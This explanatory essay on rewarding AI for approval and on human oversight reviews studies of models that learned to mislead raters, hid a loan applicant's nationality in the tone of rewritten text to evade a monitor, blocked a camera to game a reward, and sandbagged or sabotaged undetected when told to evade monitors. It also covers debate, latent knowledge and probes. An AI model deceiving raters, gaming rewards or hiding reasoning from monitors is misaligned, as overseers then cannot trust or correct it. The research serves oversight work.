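Some of the invented claims were apparently not deliberate. When the researchers asked the models whether invented claims were true, models from later in training accepted more of them. Wei and colleagues then trained the models to recognise such claims. The models learned to do this almost perfectly, but their use of dishonest tactics hardly changed.

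Penalising each dishonest tactic worked better. Over 200 steps, it reduced the number of these tactics per trial by 57% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one. Persuasiveness rose by only about a quarter with the penalty. It had risen by about three quarters in the smaller model and more than doubled in the larger one without the penalty and with less guidance in the prompt. Starting from honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini improved both results.

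The same language model played the juror and judged which tactics were dishonest. Because no people served as jurors, the experiment shows how this reward changes an adviser, but not how much people would have believed the adviser.

### Training a model to please its raters

Many developers have rewarded models for winning approval, though few set out to reward persuasion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to get high predicted ratings. If people can't tell whether an answer is right, the model may learn to give answers that seem right, whether or not they are.

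Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, and gave people three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work, although the work was hardly more often correct. On the story questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one kind of reward and from 47% to 70% with another. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

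In their ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious flaws in the training. The software cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered, and the model that supplied the reward didn't see the stories at all. Neither the model being trained nor the reward model could have done much better than guess, so the training could reward only how persuasive the argument was.

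They repeated one of the story experiments with a newer model and full stories for both sides. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer increased its reward by being less truthful. However, the newer model didn't game the reward even when they cut the stories short again, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They didn't repeat the tests with people, and accept that rewarding an AI based on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

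The original result is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces misleading models. It is better evidence about an extreme case where whoever gives the reward can't check the answer. A doctor who rates advice she can't interpret is in much the same position until she sees what happens to the patient.

### Rewarding each step by its prospects

Rewarding outcomes instead is also risky, because an AI may achieve a good recorded outcome by a method nobody would have wanted. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a form of approval reward to prevent this in tasks with several steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

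In ordinary reinforcement learning, the AI learns to choose each step for its immediate reward plus all the rewards it can expect later. It can therefore learn a step that looks pointless or harmless now but pays off afterwards. With MONA, the reward for a step is

immediate reward + overseer's approval

and nothing that happens later counts towards it. The training is myopic because the AI gains nothing from setting up future rewards. The approval is non-myopic because the overseer judges how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The AI can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer.

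The AI therefore earns no reward for advice whose merit she can't see. AlphaGo's move 37 baffled strong players, who would have given it little approval. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

### What the three experiments found

In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward if the tests were correct and another if the program passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so trivial that almost any program would pass. MONA used the same rewards but didn't count the reward for passing when training the model to write tests. The resulting model earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

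The second experiment involved a hidden message. A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

The model with ordinary training scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, but the monitor found almost nothing. The model had hidden the nationality in the tone of its rewritten text, which changed the decision in a way the monitor couldn't read. For example, it described a teacher's finances favourably when the applicant was Welsh, but described identical finances as worrying when the applicant was English. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the model's performance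 collapsed, which confirmed that it was using them.

The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and swapping the nationality made no difference. The other model may have had a reason to hide the information besides evading the monitor, since it still conveyed nationality through tone when the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning it.

In the third experiment, a program played a simple grid game in which it had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected the block going in. With ordinary training, the program learned to obstruct the camera's view with one block and then push both in for extra reward. With MONA, it pushed in one block as intended. Letting the program plan a few steps ahead improved its performance when the overseer's approval was unreliable, but letting it plan too far ahead brought the cheating back.

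The approval must not depend on the actual outcome. In another version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made the decision using the rewritten application, and approval for the rewrite depended on the result. The nationality soon reappeared in the tone of the rewrites, because it helped the copy decide "correctly".

All three tasks were artificial, and the language model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now old. In the programming experiment, the researchers told the model to start out as a bad programmer so it had room to improve.

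### What approval leaves out

MONA does nothing about deception within a single step. The AI still gains by making the overseer think a step is better than it is, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent flattery. A bare recommendation is a single step, so if the system only returns "treat" and the doctor rates the answer, MONA is the same as ordinary reward for approval, with the same incentive to sound convincing.

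Whether the lost performance is worth it depends on how often advice that nobody understands turns out to be good. If such advice does one unit of good when it is right and four units of harm when it is wrong, an overseer should want the AI to learn it only if it is right more than 80% of the time. In Go, the rules determine who has won, so a program can't merely appear to win. In medicine, an incomprehensible plan that produces good recorded outcomes might be a discovery, or it might be the equivalent of blocking the camera. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for much more capable systems than those of early 2025. They didn't recommend it for the early 2025 systems because those could do only limited damage.

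An overseer could lose less by getting help with her judgment, for instance from a debate between AIs or a prediction market, where people bet on how well a step will turn out. But this help can also lead her to approve a step for the wrong reason. In the loan experiment, traders might notice the nationality hidden in the tone and correctly bet on a high score. The overseer would then reward the hidden message without knowing it was there.

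The AI could also explain each step before she rates it, and she might then approve a good idea she would otherwise have rejected. Farquhar and colleagues warn that explanations make single-step deception more likely, because they give the AI another way to win her approval.

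## What this implies for human oversight

An AI trained to please its raters can win approval for bad advice, and even a careful rater may approve a step without seeing its real purpose. This is a serious problem when an AI system's safety depends on someone's approval. An overseer is a person whose job is to approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. The doctor becomes one if her hospital lets a system choose treatments and asks her to approve each choice.

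The theory and experiments so far suggest an argument about how much her signature is worth:

1. Approval protects patients only if the overseer's decision depends on whether the proposed action is good.
2. If she can't interpret the advice, her decision can depend on this only through the system's known reliability.
3. She can know its reliability only where people can check outcomes and the AI's incentives stay the same.
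4. Nobody has seen the outcome of an unprecedented action, and nobody can undo an irreversible one.
5. Her approval therefore adds little when an action is unprecedented or irreversible.

Most of these steps need some repair.

### What a signature is worth

Suppose the system proposes 100 treatments. Ninety of them each do one unit of good, and ten each do five units of harm. If the doctor approves all of them, the net benefit is 40. If she refuses 20% of them at random, it falls to 32 on average. If she refuses 8 of the harmful treatments and 9 of the good ones, it rises to 71.

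If each harmful treatment does 20 units of harm, approving everything leads to a net loss of 110. Refusing 20% of treatments at random reduces the loss to 88, but refusing everything would reduce it to zero, and the hospital wouldn't need a doctor for that. If the doctor's decisions have no connection to which treatments are good, they can't do better on average than the better of two fixed rules, approving everything or refusing everything.

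Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reach a similar view by asking when an overseer reduces risk. She needs the power to make a difference, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. A broken stop button leaves her without power, and a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander undermines her self-control. She needs only enough knowledge to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it.

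Oversight can also make it clear who answers for a decision, and a developer may take more care if someone will inspect the product. But Sterz and colleagues tie moral responsibility to the same knowledge, power and self-control, so a doctor who signs off on treatments but can't tell good ones from bad may take the blame without really being responsible. Inspection also gives a developer little reason to take care if it never finds anything.

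The claim about known reliability is too strong, though. The doctor may not know why the system recommends penicillin, but she can still refuse it because she knows the patient is allergic. Her own evidence then makes her decision depend on whether the treatment is good. A better premise is that she needs some evidence about the action from a source the adviser doesn't control. A track record can provide this, and so might checking the result, consulting an opposing AI or looking inside the model.

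### Checking a result without understanding it

People can confirm some answers without knowing how anyone found them. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, but anyone can check 89 and 97 by multiplying them. The check works just as well if the answer came from a lucky guess or from a system that usually gives false answers.

Machine-checked proofs do the same for much harder claims. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many but not all of the proofs have versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer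 check a proof.

A computer checks that every step of a Lean proof follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. Nobody has to understand the idea behind the proof to check it. Even if the model failed in 99 of every 100 attempts, the proofs that passed would be valid, provided the checker worked properly.

The mathematician still relies on known reliability, but relying on the checker's is much better than relying on the model's. The checker applies the same rules to every proof, and training has never rewarded it for persuading anyone.

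The check confirms only that a formal statement follows from formal definitions, so a person must still make sure that both mean what mathematicians intend. Suppose a model produces what appears to be a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous open problem. If its definition of "prime" accidentally included every odd number, the proof could be valid without solving the problem. Reading the definitions is usually much less work than following the proof, but the computer can't do it for the mathematician.

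Readers have less reason to trust proofs without a Lean version, and OpenAI accepts that some of these may contain errors. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the mathematicians who advised on the release had not endorsed the findings, and that experts usually need months or years to review a major result. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the advisers had also asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results. This information can help a reader decide how far to trust an unchecked proof, though it doesn't affect whether a machine-checked one is valid.

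A person can verify a claim while learning almost nothing else. In a zero-knowledge proof, one side convinces the other that a claim is true without revealing why. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* notes that such proofs exist for a large class of formal problems, and that researchers are still trying to extend them to informal ones. OpenAI plans to fund workshops on understanding its major results, because a valid proof doesn't by itself teach mathematicians anything they can use elsewhere.

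Most decisions that need an overseer have no formal statement to prove. An engineer can formally prove that the software in a drug pump never delivers more than 5 milligrams an hour, given a correct description of the pump, but not that this dose is safe for a particular patient. Verification therefore works best for the parts of a decision that people can state exactly, and someone still has to judge the rest.

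### Setting one AI against another

People can also get evidence that the adviser doesn't control by rewarding a second AI for finding fault with the first. *Extrapolating Volition* gives an example of what a single adviser may leave out. In medical terms, suppose a patient has a 10% chance of having a disease. A test result raises this to 40%, but a further fact about the test lowers it to 20%. The adviser knows both. If its reward depends on how useful its information seems right after the doctor reads it, it does better to mention only the test result, because a rise to 40% looks more useful than a rise to 20%. A critic rewarded for improving the doctor's estimate would have a reason to supply the missing fact.

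Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a fuller version, called debate, in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposing answers, and a person picks the winner. The idea is that she can judge a small point even when she can't judge the whole question.

Suppose one AI claims that a drug is safe for a patient with a thousand pages of medical records. It divides the claim into ten smaller claims, one for each hundred pages. An opposing AI picks the one it thinks is false, and the first AI divides that into ten again. After a third round, they are arguing about a single page, which the doctor can read herself. If page 412 shows kidney damage that makes the drug dangerous, a capable opponent will lead her to it. The first AI can expect to lose if it lies, so it does better to tell the truth.

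This works only if the opponent can find the flaw. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described cases where it can't, which they called obfuscated arguments. Suppose an AI gives an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and neither AI can work out which. The opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong, but if it has to challenge one step at random, it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one.

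The doctor can't solve this by becoming more suspicious of long arguments. If each step of a 1,000-step argument independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, there is only about a 37% chance that they all are, so she has good reason to doubt the conclusion even if every step looks fine. But an honest argument might also need 1,000 steps, and she would reject it for the same reason.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate that reduces the problem. One AI divides the claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates the probability that each is true instead of having to find the false one. They proved that an honest debater can then win without much more computing power than its opponent. The proof assumes that small errors in these probabilities don't change the overall answer, which may not hold for a long argument whose conclusion depends on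 one step.

Experiments offer some support, though most used language models in place of people. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 Elo points above its overseer, a gap at which the stronger player in chess expects to score about 91%. The estimated success rate was about 52% in a debate game and between 9% and 14% in three other games, one of which involved finding hidden flaws in computer code. Even in debate, the overseer would fail about half the time, which is poor protection against a rare disaster.

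Debate also rewards the AIs for convincing the judge, so it can reinforce any mistake that both sides can exploit and neither gains by correcting. Debate is most useful to an overseer who can reliably settle the last small question. The doctor can settle what page 412 says, but probably not whether a new treatment will have side effects in ten years.

### Inaccessible information

A debate can also leave out information that an AI has. Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict what patients will say about their pain tomorrow. The hospital can check each prediction by asking the patient. To predict well, the model may work out how much pain each patient is really in, including those who habitually understate it. But it hasn't been trained to report this.

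Christiano calls such knowledge inaccessible information. By his informal definition, information is accessible if people can check it directly, or if the simplest model that gets the checkable answers right also gets this information right. For example, a model that has learned to forecast tomorrow's weather might also forecast next week's. We have less reason to expect a model that predicts a patient's words to describe his feelings accurately, because it would need an additional mechanism to turn what it has inferred into a description people understand.

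The hospital could try to train the model to answer the extra question, rewarding correct answers where it can check them and plausible, consistent answers elsewhere. But a model could do well in this training either by reporting what it has inferred about the patient or by predicting what the trainers would believe and reporting that.

Suppose the trainers judge 100 answers and are wrong about 5 of the patients. The honest model gets 95 rewards, while the one that tells the trainers what they believe gets all 100. If the trainers find and remove those 5 cases, both models get 95 rewards, so even correct feedback gives the honest model no advantage. This is the difficulty behind the impossibility proof by Friedl and colleagues.

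In 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means the model has the knowledge but doesn't report it. They imagined an AI guarding a diamond in a vault that people watch through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the AI may know the diamond is gone while the people see nothing wrong. The researchers want an AI that answers "no" when the people ask if the diamond is still there, even though those people would have rewarded a "yes".

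None of this shows that a model will mislead people. Honest reporting might be simpler to learn, and it may carry over from easy questions to hard ones. But people who can't check the hard answers can't tell whether it has carried over, because an accurate answer and a merely convincing one would look the same to them.

Christiano doubts that an overseer could rely only on outcomes she can check, such as whether a patient is alive in a year. He imagines a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on a few easily measured figures. It would neglect anything it couldn't measure, such as its customers' goodwill or the quality of its code, and would eventually suffer for it. He also worries that people would be at a disadvantage in competition with harmful AIs, because such an AI needs only some goal that it can measure, while people who want to use AI for their own long-term good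 need it to report on that good in particular.

### Looking inside the model

If overseers can't tell from a model's answers what information it has, they might be able to tell from its internal calculations. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, point to sparse autoencoders, which translate the numbers inside a language model into features that people can often recognise. Researchers can also train a simple program, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether an answer is true. This evidence has an important advantage over an explanation, because the model didn't write it for the overseer.

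Suppose a probe flags 70% of deceptive answers and 5% of honest ones, and one answer in 100 is deceptive. By Bayes' rule, a flagged answer then has about a 12% chance of being deceptive, up from 1% before it was flagged. A flag is far from proof of deception, but the overseer can use it to decide which answers to examine more closely.

She needs to know the two rates, though, and somebody has to measure them on answers known to be deceptive. The easiest way to get such answers is to tell a model to deceive. A probe that works on those answers may not work on answers from a model that misleads people for another reason.

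The probe also faces the problem of latent knowledge. If researchers train it only on questions where people know the truth, it may learn to detect what people would believe instead of what is true, because the two match in every training case. And if developers start rewarding the model for passing the probe, they may train it to have internal calculations that look honest. The probe's results would then no longer be independent of the model's training. The probe is most useful if developers use it only for checking and test it on cases where people were confidently wrong.

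### Actions without precedent

Unprecedented and irreversible actions raise different problems, though the argument treats them alike. An overseer needs more evidence before approving an irreversible action, and a lack of precedent makes evidence harder to get. An amputation is irreversible, but surgeons can know a great deal about how earlier amputations turned out, so a system's advice on amputations can have a good track record.

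Suppose a treatment does one unit of good if it works and 99 units of permanent harm if it doesn't. The doctor should approve it only if she is at least 99% sure it will work. If the system has had no failures in 1,000 similar cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, which is below the 1% she can accept. But for a disaster so large that people would accept only a one-in-a-million risk, they would need about three million cases without a failure.

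For an unprecedented action, she may have no similar cases at all, and the system's success in familiar cases is weak evidence that it has the right picture. A defender of AI advice can reasonably answer that no case is wholly new and that a system that predicts well in many fields has probably picked up something general, but accurate predictions can also come from a wrong picture. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* that Euclid, Ptolemy and Ibn al-Haytham described the bending of light quite accurately although they had wrong ideas about how vision works. The same can be true of a neural network, because its training rewards accurate outputs whatever mechanism produces them.

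Shalyt and colleagues conclude that AI models that predict without explaining are harder to supervise and verify, and that their limitations are harder to map. They also consider the opposite view, that some AI discoveries may use mathematics people can't follow, and that insisting on human understanding would only slow progress. On that view, people might find it hard even to recognise that an AI had made an important discovery. Overseers would then also find it hard to recognise an important mistake.

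The strongest reason to keep a human in the process is that they can refuse. A doctor who knows she can't judge an unprecedented treatment may still stop it, ask for a trial on a few patients or wait for more evidence. She may also be able to replace one large step with several reversible ones. This can add a lot of safety, but it works because of a rule against taking large risks on unverified advice, which she could apply without having any opinion about the treatment. She does need to recognise which actions are risky and new, so an AI could mislead her into allowing a drastic action by describing it as routine.

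Approving an unprecedented action adds little if the overseer cannot check the result, has no evidence of her own and has no reliable critic to help her. Being able to refuse the action can still be valuable, although she loses the benefit of any good advice she refuses.

### Four jobs for an overseer

How much an overseer needs to know also depends on what her job is. People often use "oversight" for at least four different tasks.

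| Task | What she must be able to judge | Evidence she can use without the AI's reasons | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a single action | Whether this action is good | Her own knowledge of the case, or a check on the result | Let through one bad action or block one good one |
| Overriding advice | Who is more likely to be right when she and the AI disagree | A record of past disagreements | Replace a better decision with a worse one |
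| Judging training examples | Whether the AI did what it appeared to do | Examples with outcomes that people have confirmed | Teach the AI to repeat the behaviour |
| Certifying a system | How often it fails, and in what conditions | Large tests, audits and records of use | Mislead everyone who relies on the certificate |

Someone who overrides advice doesn't have to judge every case alone. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a system gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system decides when the set has one answer, and a person chooses among the answers when it has several. This improved the combined accuracy of person and system on some tasks. The probability is an average over cases like those used to set up the system, so it offers little reassurance about a case unlike them.

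Mistakes about training examples are particularly harmful when they are all biased in the same direction. Lang and Forré recall an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rated how well it grasped a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but raters thought it was holding the ball and gave it a good rating. Occasional wrong button presses would have tended to cancel out, but this mistake meant the AI could earn approval repeatedly by placing the hand there.

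Lang and Forré propose treating each rating as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened. If developers know she thought the hand was holding the ball, they can conclude she values grasping, and reward the AI for actually grasping the ball.

A rating can be ambiguous even to people who know what the rater believed. Suppose a doctor gives 5 points to a case in which she thinks the patient recovered and went home early. She might value recovery at 4 and going home early at 1, or the other way round. If she also rates a case in which she thinks the patient recovered but stayed longer, people can work out both values from the two ratings. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs vary enough between cases to separate all the features that can vary in practice.

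Their work is theoretical, and nobody knows exactly what raters believe. They suggest using large AI models to help represent those beliefs. This might work, but someone would have to check that the models represent those beliefs accurately enough.

Certifying a system is in some ways easier than approving its actions one by one. A certifier can run thousands of tests, choose cases with known answers and take her time. She can count the wrong outputs without understanding any of them. But she also has to predict how the system will behave later, in situations she hasn't seen. Her prediction depends most on the new cases being like the tests and on the system behaving the same way when nobody is testing it.

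A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a doctor who can do one of these jobs can do the others. She may know when to override a diagnosis, because she has disagreed with the system for years and seen how those cases turned out, and still be unable to tell whether the next version is safe to use.

### Article 14

European law already requires human oversight for some AI systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending and medicine. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

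- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely.

The list covers much of what Sterz and colleagues call power and knowledge. Power is easier to provide than knowledge. A provider can install a stop button and test it, but it is harder to establish whether the overseer knows when to press it. The article requires providers to enable her to remain aware of automation bias, but she can be aware of the bias and still have it.

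"Interpret the output correctly" is also ambiguous. It could require the overseer to know what the output refers to, or to know the reasons for it. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so many systems might be unable to comply if the law required her to know the full reasons. If she needs to know only what the output refers to, far more systems could comply, but she would have to rely on other evidence to tell good advice from bad. The article mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available", which suggests that the standard depends partly on what technology can offer.

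The article sets the aim of preventing or minimising risks, but it doesn't specify how to measure whether an overseer's decisions achieve this. A bank could give its loan officers training, explanations and an override button, and they might still approve the same bad loans as before. The experiments with radiologists and loan specialists suggest that someone should test this directly, by comparing the decisions people make with the system, the decisions people make without it, and the decisions the system makes alone.

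A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of false matches get past both, but the figure could be as high as 10% if the same lookalikes fool them both. The rule suits this task better than most because people can compare a face with a photograph or ask for identity papers without knowing how the system found the match.

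These duties don't apply yet because a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in one annex to the law, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (December 2026) gives these dates, which match earlier announcements. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the earlier date covers creditworthiness assessments and hiring, and the later one covers medical devices. The bank's loan system would come under Article 14 about eight months before the doctor's diagnostic system, if both count as high-risk.

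The same article attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. In general, systems on the market before these dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. A doctor could therefore keep using an older system for years without the protections of Article 14.

A company can't necessarily avoid the rules by having an employee sign each decision. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidance on employment considers how much the AI actually influences a decision, so a system can still count as high-risk even if a human formally has the last word. As with the doctor's random refusals, knowing that a person made a decision tells us little about what the decision depends on.

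### Written reasoning that is harder to monitor

Developers have access to evidence that most users don't, because many recent AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or another AI can read these steps for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. Unlike an ordinary explanation, the steps are part of how the model does its work, so they may reveal things that the final answer leaves out.

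In mid-2025, researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI's more detailed safety document calls the drop "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

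OpenAI tested this partly by telling Astra to evade its monitors. The model could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes went unnoticed when it carried out sabotage the testers had requested. A certifier who relied on its test results and written reasoning could therefore be wrong about what it can do. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

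These tests show what Astra can do when told to evade detection, not what it does in ordinary use. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

However, fewer flags could have two explanations. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 20 of every 1,000 tasks and the monitor caught 16. If the monitor flags Astra 8 times in 1,000 tasks, Astra may have misbehaved 10 times, with the monitor still catching 80% of cases, or 20 times, with the monitor catching only 40%. The second explanation is more plausible if the flags depend heavily on written reasoning, and less so if they depend on the model's actions. OpenAI's other evaluations support the view that Astra behaves better, but fewer flags alone can't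 establish this when the model has also become harder to monitor.

The company says it takes the trend seriously and that the results show the need for ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning. Candidates include probes and other tools for looking inside a model, and tests that compare what a model did with what it was supposed to do. The tests don't require anyone to trust what the model wrote.

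Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that lets a model pass its calculations through the same layers several times before it writes anything. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies, which they feared would copy and extend the technique until people couldn't read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Such a standard would need an agreed way to measure how much misbehaviour a monitor misses, including misbehaviour that nobody asked the model to produce.
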